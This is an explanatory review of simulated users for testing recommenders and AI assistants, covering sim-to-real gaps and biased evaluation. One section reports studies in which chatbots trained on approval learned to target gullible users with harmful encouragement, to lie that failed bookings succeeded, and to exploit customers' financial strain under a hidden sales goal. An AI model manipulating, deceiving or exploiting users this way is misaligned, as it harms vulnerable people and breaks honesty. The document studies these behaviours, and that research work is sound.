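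### Separating a recommender's effect from the user's taste

If the users of a food app order a lot of dessert, the log doesn't show whether the app encouraged them or gave them what they already wanted. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (Yao, Halpern and colleagues, 2020) proposed separating these explanations with simulated users whose tastes the researchers choose. For decades, researchers had used simulation to evaluate search and recommendation systems, but mostly to measure accuracy or diversity.

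Each of their simulated users has a choice rule, which selects an item from the recommended list, and a feedback rule, which rates it. A user with no preferences picks at random and likes everything. If such users receive increasingly popular items, their preferences can't be the reason. To give users a preference, the researchers made the probability of choosing item v proportional to e^(α × ρ(v)), where ρ(v) is the item's popularity. A positive α favours popular items, a negative α favours obscure ones, and a larger absolute value means a stronger preference.

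Yao and colleagues measured how much the popularity of recommended items jumped at the first recommendation, how fast it changed over later steps, and its final level. They first tested a standard recommender trained on about a million film ratings. Each simulated user started with a real person's viewing history and chose another 150 films. For users with no preferences, the first recommendations were much more popular than the films in their histories, but popularity then declined for almost all users. A test of a single recommendation would have found only the jump. Part of the decline may have occurred because the recommender could not repeat a film and the collection had fewer than 4,000.

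The second test used a large commercial recommender with millions of items. Each simulated user started with one random item, then picked at random from lists of ten. The table gives popularity as a percentile, so an item at 80 is more popular than 80% of the collection.

| Popularity of the starting item | Average start | Change at the first recommendation | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 13.8 | +66.1 | 81.9 |
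| Second quarter | 37.1 | +45.9 | 82.4 |
| Third quarter | 62.5 | +20.1 | 82.9 |
| Highest quarter | 88.4 | −1.5 | 84.0 |

Simulated users with no preferences were soon choosing from fairly popular items, wherever they started. The average popularity of their items hardly changed after the first jump, but individual users differed widely. Popularity rose for about 41% of users, and for the top 5% it rose by at least 0.44 points per step, equivalent to 22 points over 50 steps.

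The recommender responded only partly to users' tastes. Users who strongly preferred popular items quickly reached the most popular ones, but users who avoided popular items still ended up with items of medium popularity. After the first step, item popularity on average drifted away from what the user preferred, whether the user liked or avoided popular items.

Nobody chooses entirely at random, so these figures do not predict what new customers will watch. Yao and colleagues used simple simulated users to isolate the recommender's influence and to look for bad experiences that are "unlikely, but still possible". If a few people would skip meals for dessert, the food app's owner would want to know whether the app encourages them. The simulation updated each user's history after every choice but never retrained the recommender, so it leaves out the slower feedback that occurs when a recommender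 is trained on choices it influenced.

### Artificial viewers on the real YouTube

A simulated user without preferences cannot show how a recommender affects people with strong views. Critics had accused YouTube's recommender of leading viewers towards extreme political videos. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim on YouTube itself, using scripted accounts (bots) that stayed logged in.

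The researchers started from 15 months of browsing records covering 87,988 people in the United States. They selected 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each, 32 from viewers of centrist news and 93 from viewers of far-right content. Far-right histories made up only about 1% of all those available, so a random sample of this size would have contained one or two. For each history, the experiment had three stages:

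1. Shared learning phase. Four bots watched the real viewer's first 60 videos in the same order, which gave the recommender the same evidence about all of them.
2. Split. For the next 60 videos, a control bot continued with the real viewer's history. The other three followed recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar's first 30, and one picked at random from the homepage's first 15.
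3. Comparison. The researchers gave each video a partisanship score based on its channel, then subtracted the score of each recommendation-following bot from that of the control bot.

A positive difference means the real viewer chose more partisan videos than the bot found by following recommendations. The team ran each experiment two or three times on average, which produced 1,304 sequences of 120 videos.

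The difference was positive for all three rules, meaning that on average, relying on recommendations led to less partisan viewing than the real people had chosen. In a regression that accounted for viewing history, the baseline gap was 0.016 for random sidebar videos, 0.029 for the top sidebar video and 0.047 for the homepage, on a scale where the standard deviation across videos was 0.08. Each far-right video in the learning phase widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, so 20 of them added about 0.04 to 0.06. The gap was small for centrist viewers. Results were similar for viewers of far-left content, and for heavy far-right viewers when the bots also subscribed to those viewers' favourite channels.

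The comparison needs both the bots and a log of the real viewer's choices. Bots that only follow recommendations might find partisan videos, but they can't show whether the viewer would have watched even more of them. The log shows what the viewer chose, but not where following the recommendations would have led.

In a second experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues simulated a change in taste by having a bot watch 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switch to a centrist's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after another 30 to 40 videos, but a few were still on the homepage after 90. Starting with 120 videos from the far-right history slowed the homepage's adjustment but not the sidebar's. Even if a log includes a viewer whose taste changes this abruptly, it has no record of the same viewer without the change.

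Because the recommender was real, the experiment did not need a model of how YouTube works. Its main weaknesses are in how it simulates users. The control bot's history may not reflect the real viewer's taste alone, since the viewer saw recommendations while choosing videos. The bots' tastes also stay fixed whatever they watch, so the experiment can't show whether months of recommendations make people want more extreme videos. The bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days. They ran in early 2023, after YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce harmful recommendations, so the results may not apply to the earlier system that prompted the accusation.

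### Changing the mix of users

As with a reweighted log, a policy's average performance for any mixture of users is

V = Σₖ qₖ vₖ

where vₖ is the result with users of type k and qₖ is their share of the population. Simulation can also estimate v for types that the log lacks. The shares q must still come from information about real people.

Simulated users are often more patient and forthcoming than real ones, so some researchers deliberately build difficult users. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) simulated people who ask for unavailable services, wander off topic, lose patience or send incomplete messages. The impatient user may get angry when the assistant reports a failure or takes too long. Anger becomes more likely each time this happens, and once angry, the user stays hostile. A separate program checks that the user eventually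 supplies every necessary fact, so missing information can't explain the assistant's failures.

One assistant, based on Qwen3-235B, completed 77.8% of booking tasks with cooperative users but only 57.3% with users who wandered off topic. If one user in ten wandered, the formula would give 0.9 × 77.8 + 0.1 × 57.3 = 75.8%. If half did, it would give 67.6%. In the simulations, all the models also apologised far more to impatient users, and the apologies used up some of the limited steps the models had to finish the task. Conversations with patient users might never reveal this problem.

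Combinations of traits can also affect an assistant's success rate. In *ECom-Bench* (2025), a customer-support assistant succeeded in 58.3% of attempts with calm, patient and clear customers and 40.0% with angry, impatient and vague ones. The test used only 20 tasks, chosen because personas strongly affected them, so the gap would probably be smaller across ordinary requests.

*AgentWorld* (2026) creates a population by drawing each user's personality traits from bell curves whose averages and spreads the developer chooses. This makes it easy to generate hundreds of mostly disagreeable users, but the chosen average is not evidence of how disagreeable real users are.

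*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) uses real conversations to guide how varied its simulated users are. A program writes up to ten personas for a task, and each persona talks to an assistant. The researchers describe every conversation with 19 measurements, such as message length and how often the user pushes back. They score the program on whether these measurements resemble those of real users and whether the personas cover the same range. A language model then revises the program to improve its score.

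The coverage score averages the distance from each real user to the nearest persona and from each persona to the nearest real user. It does not measure whether the personas match the proportions of real users. If 90% of real users were patient and 10% impatient, a set of five patient and five impatient personas could get a perfect score. A developer would have to reweight the personas to estimate average performance.

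Changing one trait can also change another by accident. In *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) told simulated film viewers to browse for longer without changing their tastes. In one simulator, average satisfaction rose from 3.06 to 6.51 even when only one recommendation in ten was a good match. Adding more persistent users to this simulator would therefore make even a poor recommender look better. In real ratings data, by contrast, more active users gave lower ratings on average. Giving the simulator an explicit standard for each user, based on that person's history, reduced the problem.

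For the advice assistant, an important trait is users' willingness to object when it corrects them. Suppose open-minded users approve of 90% of corrections and defensive users approve of 40%, while both groups approve of agreement 70% of the time. If a share d of users is defensive, overall approval of corrections is

0.90 − 0.50 × d

Corrections therefore get more approval than agreement when fewer than 40% of users are defensive. The 75% approval rate in case one corresponds to 30% of users being defensive. A developer could try to estimate the share of defensive users with a survey or a small trial. If the 90% and 40% figures came from a simulator, the developer would need to check them too.

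### Rare and vulnerable users

A good average can hide serious harm to a small group. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed how training on approval could produce this pattern. The researchers had Llama 3 8B, a small safety-trained model, talk to simulated users. Another model supplied the users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and the researchers trained Llama on the results over several rounds.

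In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for people tempted by harmful behaviour such as drug abuse. Some users had backgrounds that implied they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, while the others were independent. The simulator rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the harmful behaviour only when the user was in the first group. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the gullible users' descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

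This resembles case two, except that the conflict between approval and benefit affects only a small group. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. A random sample of 100 users from the same population would include two gullible users on average, and none about 13% of the time (0.98 to the power 100). Testing 500 users of each type and weighting the results by 2% for gullible users and 98% for the rest would be far more informative.

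Adding safety examples to the training data did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up to three quarters of the data. In another setting, a chatbot learned to falsely tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered out conversations that a second model judged harmful, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking.

All the users were simulated, and the gullible ones approved of harmful encouragement because the researchers designed their feedback that way. The experiments therefore show what this kind of training can do if such users exist, but not whether 2% of real users are like this. The researchers argue that the danger is credible as long as a small minority of real users gives such feedback, which is a much weaker assumption than treating the simulated users as typical.

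A recent follow-up, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), studied whether existing models exploit vulnerable people, without being trained to, when a business gives them a hidden sales goal. It used pairs of customer messages that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". Each model's hidden goal was to promote whichever option that model would not normally recommend. In one example, a model that normally recommended a $420 refund told a customer to take a $150 voucher because money was tight.

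To isolate the effect of vulnerability, Jiang and colleagues measured how much the goal increased exploitation of vulnerable customers, then subtracted the increase for the matched customers. Across nine open models, the remaining effect was 10.4 percentage points for financial strain, 6.7 for distress, and slightly negative for customers who said they knew little about the subject. Of the 15 models tested, 14 promoted the hidden goal, and 12 used distress or financial strain to do it. The exception, GPT-6.1 Sol, promoted the goal in at most 2.1% of replies. Each simulated customer sends only one message, so the study measures what the models write but not whether anyone would take the voucher.

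### Stress tests and forecasts

A stress test checks whether harm is possible, and a single convincing case can show that it is. A forecast of how common harm will be has to estimate Σ qₖ vₖ for the people who will use the system, which requires the right share of each type of user and simulated users who behave like real people of that type.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a stress test for chatbot behaviour that could harm people with mental-health problems. The test combined five vulnerabilities, such as depression and psychosis, with six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky action, to create 30 simulated users. A language model played each user three times with each of nine chatbots, for 810 conversations. Another model scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

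Scores were highest for simulated users with psychosis or mania and tended to rise as conversations went on. They were significantly lower for mentally healthy simulated users with the same aims, so the vulnerability itself made a difference. The team also re-ran conversations from just before the first seriously concerning reply, once with the user's original message as a control and once with a calmer version, which led to a less concerning reply.

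The average scores don't estimate how often real conversations go wrong, because the simulated user was told to provoke a failure, the conversation ended once the simulated user judged that it had succeeded, and every profile had equal weight. Weilnhammer and colleagues call their results a "risk floor" because 30 profiles can't represent the variety of real patients. The term is reasonable if it means that real users may encounter further kinds of failure. But the results don't set a minimum failure rate, since most real users aren't trying to cause a failure.

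The choice of simulator also affects the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 when Claude models played the user and judged the replies, and 1.9 when GPT-5 did both. Both averages were better than the other chatbots' scores, although the researchers tested those chatbots only with the Claude models. *SimAI* (2026), which tested three chatbots with 42 simulated vulnerable users, similarly notes that its results describe responses to simulated users rather than to real patients.

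OpenAI's Deployment Simulation is a forecast because it samples real messages in roughly the proportions in which people send them. To turn a stress test into a forecast, a developer would need to remove the instructions to provoke failure and find out how common each type of user is. Suppose a policy causes harm in 30% of simulated conversations with vulnerable users and 0.1% of those with everyone else. The same simulated conversations would then imply an overall rate of 0.4% if vulnerable users account for 1% of real conversations, and 1.6% if they account for 5%.

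## How simulated users differ from real people

A test with simulated users can forecast how a system will do with the public only if those users behave like people. Researchers have borrowed a term from robotics, the sim-to-real gap, for the difference between results in simulation and results with real people or systems. For users, the gap has three parts:

- Behaviour: what simulated users write and do, including how much they explain, whether they object and when they leave.
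- Success: how often the system completes its task with them.
- Ratings: how they judge the system afterwards.

A simulator can match real users in one respect and differ from them in others. For example, a simulated customer might write curt, convincing messages but give the highest rating to an agent that sent the refund to the wrong card.

### The same tasks with people and with simulators

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured all three parts on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles 165 customer requests to an airline or an online shop. A language model normally plays the customer, but the researchers recruited 451 people in the United States to do it, in three separate groups that each covered every task. They also ran the tasks with 31 language models as customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

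They summarised the results in an index from 0 to 100, which averages four scores for behaviour, one for success and one for ratings. The behaviour scores compare how common a feature is among simulated users (M) and among people (H):

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

Polite expressions appeared in 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an overall index of 76.0, while groups of human participants scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1, and the much stronger Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2.

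The simulated customers were too cooperative. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. In one task, a person returning an air purifier typed little more than a name and postcode and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o explained everything in full sentences and finished in three. In another, the agent opened the wrong booking, and the person replied "Wrong reservation" and repeated it. GPT-4o instead apologised and asked the agent to add three bags to a booking the agent had just said was for a different trip.

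Such customers make the agent's job easier. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people and a higher share with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. A lower completion rate doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic, though. The agent completed fewer tasks than it did with people when the users were simulated by four models that developers had trained to imitate users or human conversation. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated role-play instructions.

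For the ratings, people and GPT-5.1 scored the same conversations. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human-like the agent was were higher than people's by 55% of the length of the scale, and its overall ratings were higher by 18%. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. The success rates above come from the benchmark's automatic check, but participants considered 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful. A simulator might therefore be a poor guide to how satisfied people would be, even if it predicted the benchmark's success rate perfectly.

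Prompting a simulator to avoid these faults can reduce one and make others worse. On 50 of the tasks, the team told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back, and show frustration after errors, among other things. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with a human rate of 6%, and displays of emotion became rarer. Overall, the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was only one prompt on one model, so it doesn't show that prompting can't work.

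### Which people simulators represent worst

Most of those participants spoke English as their main language, and all lived in one country. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated users with a wider range of people, from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person did four of 18 τ-bench shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty and calculated a calibration error:

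E = Σᵢ wᵢ × |pᵢ − sᵢ|

where pᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of people's attempts at that level.

Calibration error can be large even when average success rates match. With White speakers of Standard American English, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts, close to its 50% with simulated users, but the calibration error was 11.7 percentage points. With Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), it succeeded in 39.4% of attempts, and the calibration error was 20.3 points.

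| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| Standard American English, 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| AAVE, 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
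| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference in success between the two American groups remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, although only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age group. The study can't establish that dialect itself caused the difference, because race and dialect always went together in the sample. Differences in success between countries were not statistically significant. Small differences in calibration error also mean little, because with about 40 people doing four tasks each, even a perfect simulator would show an error of roughly 5 points by chance.

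Across all American participants, simulation made the hardest tasks look too hard and some moderate ones too easy. On the tasks the agent never completed with simulated users, it succeeded in 30.8% of attempts with people. On tasks it completed 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded in 39.0% of attempts with people. Part of this pattern may arise because the researchers sorted the tasks by their results in five simulated runs. If the agent's true success rate on a task with simulated users were 20%, it would still fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8 to the power 5), which would put the task in the 0% group. The sorting can't explain the differences between groups of people, because they all drew from the same 18 tasks.

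Changing only the simulator also changed the results. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The researchers could not tell whether the newer model was more capable or had seen the benchmark during training. A developer who switched simulators between tests of two agents could mistake a nine-point difference like this for an improvement in the agent.

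Simulated users can also mislead developers about what to fix. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the failures with people. Most failures with people began with the user, for example when the user misunderstood something or only partly followed an instruction. A developer who saw only the simulated failures might work on the agent's accuracy when it most needed to get better at handling confused customers.

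Prompting had mixed effects here too. Telling the simulated user to be less polite reduced the calibration error for AAVE speakers by 4.9 points but raised it for speakers of Standard American English by 2.4. Giving it a typical local name and a home city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points and raised it for Kenyans by 8.6.

The human success rates in the two studies, 63.6% and 45.2% for Americans, are not directly comparable because the studies used different agents, tasks and participants. Zhou and colleagues used a newer agent and all 165 tasks. Seshadri and colleagues chose equal numbers of tasks from each difficulty level, which gave them a harder set. With GPT-4o as both agent and customer, the success rate was 67.8% on all the shopping tasks but 50% on the 18 they chose. Zhou and colleagues also kept only conversations that passed a check on role-play quality, which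 may have raised their success rate.

### Customers who do not leave

In both studies, people acted out goals that the researchers gave them. Someone playing a customer with a faulty air purifier may get annoyed, but isn't deciding whether to give up on a real return. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) instead used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents seeking partners for their adult children. 793 of these customers paid.

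Chen stopped 374 of the conversations at up to three points each and asked a language model to write the customer's next message, given the customer's profile and the conversation so far. A second model then placed the real and simulated messages on a five-stage scale: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) and deciding (4). If the simulated stage minus the real stage is positive, the simulated customer was keener than the real one.

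The average difference between simulated and real users was 0.09 of a stage for people who eventually bought and 0.40 for those who didn't. Among non-buyers, real users resisted in 25.1% of messages and simulated users in 13.5%, while the share considering a purchase was 21.9% for real users and 40.1% for simulated ones. Where one real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked about the price. The simulator made people who were losing interest seem to be considering a purchase, but it didn't inflate the share at the deciding stage, which was 4.3% for both groups.

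Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. The difference for non-buyers fell to 0.10, but buyers now seemed too reluctant, at −0.19. The distance between the two groups only fell from 0.30 to 0.29, and Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other.

That conclusion is too strong, because even a perfect simulator would show a distance between the groups. Suppose that, at some point in a conversation, half of customers lose interest, and only those who stay interested buy. The conversation so far doesn't show which kind of customer to simulate, so a perfect simulator would produce a customer who loses interest half the time. Its customers would then seem too interested compared with real non-buyers and not interested enough compared with real buyers. A fairer test is the average error across all customers, which should be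 near zero. Weighting the two groups by their real shares (28% buyers and 72% non-buyers) gives an average error of 0.31 of a stage for the original simulator and about 0.02 for the instructed one. The original simulator did overstate customers' interest, but the instruction may have corrected much of that on average.

The gap between simulated and real customers depended on what the agent had just done. After a sales pitch, 45.3% of real customers were considering a purchase, compared with 75.2% of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. Training an agent on these simulated customers would make pitching look far more effective than it is. The evidence comes from a single service, and no human checked the model-generated classifications, although a classifier from a different model family gave similar results.

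### Assistant bias

Many researchers attribute this eagerness to assistant bias, where a model trained to be helpful keeps cooperating even when it plays someone else. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for this bias in a model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They had the model Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on each of 720 real conversations twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. They then subtracted the average assistant activations from the average user activations, which largely cancels out the topics of the conversations and leaves a direction, v, associated with the user's role.

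The researchers could then push the model towards that role by changing its activations h while it wrote:

h′ = h + α × ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

where α sets the strength of the push and ‖h‖ is the overall size of the activations. The directions for most of the 20 assistant-like traits they examined, including cooperativeness, pointed away from v, though only moderately. Pushing the model towards the user's role made its messages shorter and more casual, and pushing it the other way made them longer and more formal. This suggests that the bias has an identifiable basis inside the model and isn't just a matter of poorly written prompts.

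However, the push was too crude to produce realistic users. The team gave the model 735 real conversations, each of which the user left after eight turns, and asked it after every turn whether the user would now give up. The model predicted an early exit in 48.4% of conversations without the push and 66.8% with the strongest push. It picked the correct turn in at most 5.9% of conversations. When the model played a mathematics student, the strongest push raised the share of messages containing a mistake from 12.7% to 24.7%, compared with 9.7% for real students. The push also made simulated users less like the particular people described in their prompts.

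Even without a push, activation in the user's direction declined during conversations of 20 to 40 messages. A simulated user may therefore start out convincing but become more like an assistant, which is a particular problem for tests of long conversations. Most of these results come from one fairly small model, and other models judged how realistic its messages were.

### How agreeable users hide the cost of a bad policy

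A simulated user can expose an entrenched habit only if it reacts differently to the habit and to its alternative. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated user that asked two agents for a package for a new YouTube channel, including a logo and a banner. One agent made both images, while the other supplied only text prompts for making them with a different tool. The simulated user called both results "perfect", so its feedback gave no reason to prefer the agent that had made the images.

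The same fault could hide the advice assistant's mistake in case one, where 70% of real users approve of agreement and 75% approve of correction. If a simulator turned half of all objections into approval, it would report 85% for agreement and 87.5% for correction, reducing correction's lead from 5 points to 2.5. If it instead turned 60% of objections to agreement into approval, but only 20% of objections to correction, it would report 88% for agreement and 80% for correction, and the developer would keep the flattering policy. Chen's results suggest that such uneven errors are realistic, because the simulated customers were much too receptive to a pitch but reacted almost normally to a neutral question.

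Agreeable simulated users can also make a policy look better than it is. If a simulated user accepts every correction gratefully, a candidate policy that corrects people rudely or needlessly will score as well as a tactful one.

If simulated users never leave, the simulation also can't measure how many real users would give up. Suppose 1,000 people try an unhelpful assistant, 300 give up before the end, and 560 of the remaining 700 approve. Approval is 80% among those who stay, but only 56% of everyone who tried the assistant ended up satisfied. A real log would at least show the 300 unfinished conversations, so in this respect the simulation could be less informative than the log it was supposed to improve on.

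### Right order, wrong numbers

Defenders of simulation can reply that a developer choosing between two policies needs only to know which is better. Let V(π) be a policy's real result, and b(π) the amount by which the simulator overstates it. The simulated difference between two policies is then

[V(π₁) − V(π₂)] + [b(π₁) − b(π₂)]

An error that affects both policies equally cancels out when they are compared, as with OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour. But if the errors differ by more than the policies do, the ranking can reverse, as in the advice example. The two τ-bench studies can't show how often that happens, because the people in each study used only one agent.

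The best evidence in favour of simulated users comes from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used one of nine AI assistants for mathematics tutoring or for writing a document, then rated it. Simulated users attempted the same tasks, and GPT-4o rated their conversations. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings across 27 combinations of assistant and task type, using a rank correlation in which 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. With a basic prompt, the correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. Adding a profile of the user's habits and preferences to the prompt raised it to 0.77 and 0.70, at less than 3% of the cost of human evaluation.

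Some of the remaining disagreement came from the rater rather than the simulated users. Even when GPT-4o rated the original human conversations, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for writing. Replacing the people with simulated users therefore lowered the correlation only slightly in tutoring, but more in writing. However, the researchers extracted each profile from the real person's conversation, which a developer would not have for a new group of users. In the writing task, people also gave similar ratings to every assistant except two weak ones, so a simulator could match human ratings fairly well just by giving those two lower ratings. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* reports that, at every model size tested, its trained simulators' ratings matched the human ratings in this collection better than prompted simulators' ratings did.

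Zhou, Hsu and colleagues ran a harder test, with nine agents that build things such as web apps and games. They ranked the agents by how real users had reacted in about 1,000 conversations with each, then had six simulators produce their own rankings from 351 other real sessions. The best simulator, which used the SimulatorArena method, reached a Kendall correlation of 0.67 with the real-user ranking, meaning it put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order. A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.44, or 26 pairs right, compared with about 18 for guessing. The same model classified the reactions of both real and simulated users, so its biases may have made the rankings agree more than they should.

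The simulator that ranked the agents best was less realistic than the one based on Claude Sonnet 5. It scored 79 out of 100 for matching real users' overall behaviour and 74 for staying true to individual users, while the Claude Sonnet 5 simulator scored 87 and 83. A developer who chose a simulator for its realism would have got a worse ranking of the agents.

Realism checks can also miss errors that distort rankings. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues told simulated users to favour one agent by excusing its mistakes, and none of the four existing sets of measures they tried detected this. When they told simulated users to approve broken work, even the best measure in one of those sets almost always scored these users as better than normal simulated users. Comparing the simulated ranking with the real one revealed the favouritism, but not when it was rare. The unbiased set of conversations got the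 better score 84% of the time when half the sampled conversations were affected, but only 55% of the time, close to chance, when a tenth were.

Neither ranking study compared a policy that flatters users with one that corrects them. A tutor that explains well or an agent that builds a working app will tend to please both real and simulated users, so it is easier for simulated users to rank such policies correctly. The advice assistant's two policies differ mainly in how readily they displease people, and displeasure is the reaction that simulated users reproduce least reliably.

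## Simulators fitted to the deployed policy's own data

Fitting a simulator to real conversations is an obvious way to make its users more lifelike. But most of the conversations a developer has on record come from the deployed policy, so the simulator may repeat the mistake it was meant to expose. The argument has four steps:

1. The developer fits the simulator to data from the deployed policy.
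2. These data contain no reactions to actions the policy never took.
3. The simulator's predictions about those actions therefore come from its built-in assumptions.
4. If those assumptions match the mistaken belief that keeps the policy from trying the actions, the simulation confirms the belief.

### Ten thousand agreements and no corrections

Suppose the advice assistant has agreed with 10,000 users, and 7,000 of them approved. Let a be the approval rate for agreement and c the approval rate for correction. The likelihood, which is the probability of this log for given values of a and c, is

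L(a, c) = a⁷⁰⁰⁰ × (1 − a)³⁰⁰⁰

Because c does not appear in the likelihood, the log is equally probable whether users would approve of every correction or none. Fitting the simulator sets a to 70%, but c still depends entirely on the developer's assumptions.

Suppose the simulator starts from the assistant's estimate that users approve of 40% of corrections, weighted as if it came from four approvals in ten trials. After 10,000 agreements, the estimate is still 40%. After 20 real corrections with 15 approvals, it would be (4 + 15) / (10 + 20), or 63%. After 200 with 150 approvals, it would be 73%, which puts correction ahead of agreement.

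Simulating more users reduces the margin of error but doesn't correct a wrong answer. With 100,000 simulated users, the developer would measure 40% approval for corrections with a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this chance variation from uncertainty about the simulator's own parameters, which doesn't shrink as the simulation gets larger.

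The fourth step is the easiest to dispute, because a simulator with different assumptions could fit the same log and predict 70% approval for corrections. It could also predict 30%, as the one-number model of Xu and colleagues would. But a simulator doesn't need to match the assistant's exact estimate to keep the assistant's policy in place, because any prediction below 70% makes agreeing look better than correcting.

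The assistant and the simulator are most likely to share assumptions when they have a common origin. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate a reply. If a developer reuses that network to produce the simulated users' ratings, the test compares the network's predictions with themselves, so their agreement is no evidence that they are right. A milder version of the problem can arise when the assistant and the simulated user are built on the same language model.

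### Sharing the wrong measure

In case two, even a perfect simulator of approval would favour agreement, because agreement does get more approval. The assistant and the simulator share approval as their reward signal, so a test that uses only approval can't show that it is the wrong signal.

Adding a second grader may not help either. In *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026), people shopped for clothes with an AI assistant and then rated how they had felt at each turn. A language model and a group of outside human raters judged the same conversations. Both sets of satisfaction scores correlated only weakly with the shoppers' own (Kendall correlations of 0.165 and 0.155), but much more strongly with each other (0.579). A developer who checked the model's scores against the outside raters' would have judged them fairly reliable, although neither set was a good guide to how the shoppers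 felt. In case two, even the shoppers' own ratings would be the wrong measure if satisfied customers were no better off.

### Users who have already left

The deployed policy also affects which people are in the log. Suppose half of the advice assistant's users want correction and 20% of those users leave each month, while everyone else stays. After six months, the remaining share of the original users who want correction is

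0.5 × 0.8⁶ / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8⁶) = 0.21

Suppose users who want correction approve of 95% of corrections and 50% of agreements, while other users approve of 55% of corrections and 90% of agreements. At launch, the average approval rates are the same as in case one.

| | At launch | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Users who want correction | 50% | 21% |
| Approval of agreement | 70% | 82% |
| Approval of correction, if tried | 75% | 63% |

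Approval of the assistant rises by 12 points without any change in its behaviour, because the people who disliked it have left. A simulator that reproduced every remaining user perfectly would now score agreement 19 points above correction, although correction would have been better for the original users. Checking the simulator against current users wouldn't reveal the problem, because its predictions are right for them.

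New arrivals slow this process but may not stop it. If a newcomer replaces each person who leaves, and half of newcomers want correction, the share who want it is down to 27% after six months and still falling. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a similar simulation of a platform with 1,000 users in two groups, where people left if they received no recommendation and new users took their place. One group shrank from 504 members to 89 over 10,000 steps. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) likewise describes how a balanced population can settle into an unbalanced one when users who get no recommendations leave.

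A developer who knew the original mix of users could reweight the simulated ones to match it. In the example, giving each type half the weight restores the correct figures of 70% and 75%. But reweighting by group fails if, within a group, the users who stayed differ from those who left. In the simulated platform, only the most interested members of each group stayed, so giving the smaller group more weight would have counted its most interested members several times.

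The loss can also reinforce itself. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) analyses a model in which people who receive inaccurate decisions are more likely to leave. As a group shrinks, the system adapts to the users who remain and serves that group less well, so more of its members leave. People may also choose a different service from the start. In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026), users choose between platforms based partly on habit and partly on how well each platform's model works for them, and each platform learns only from its own users.

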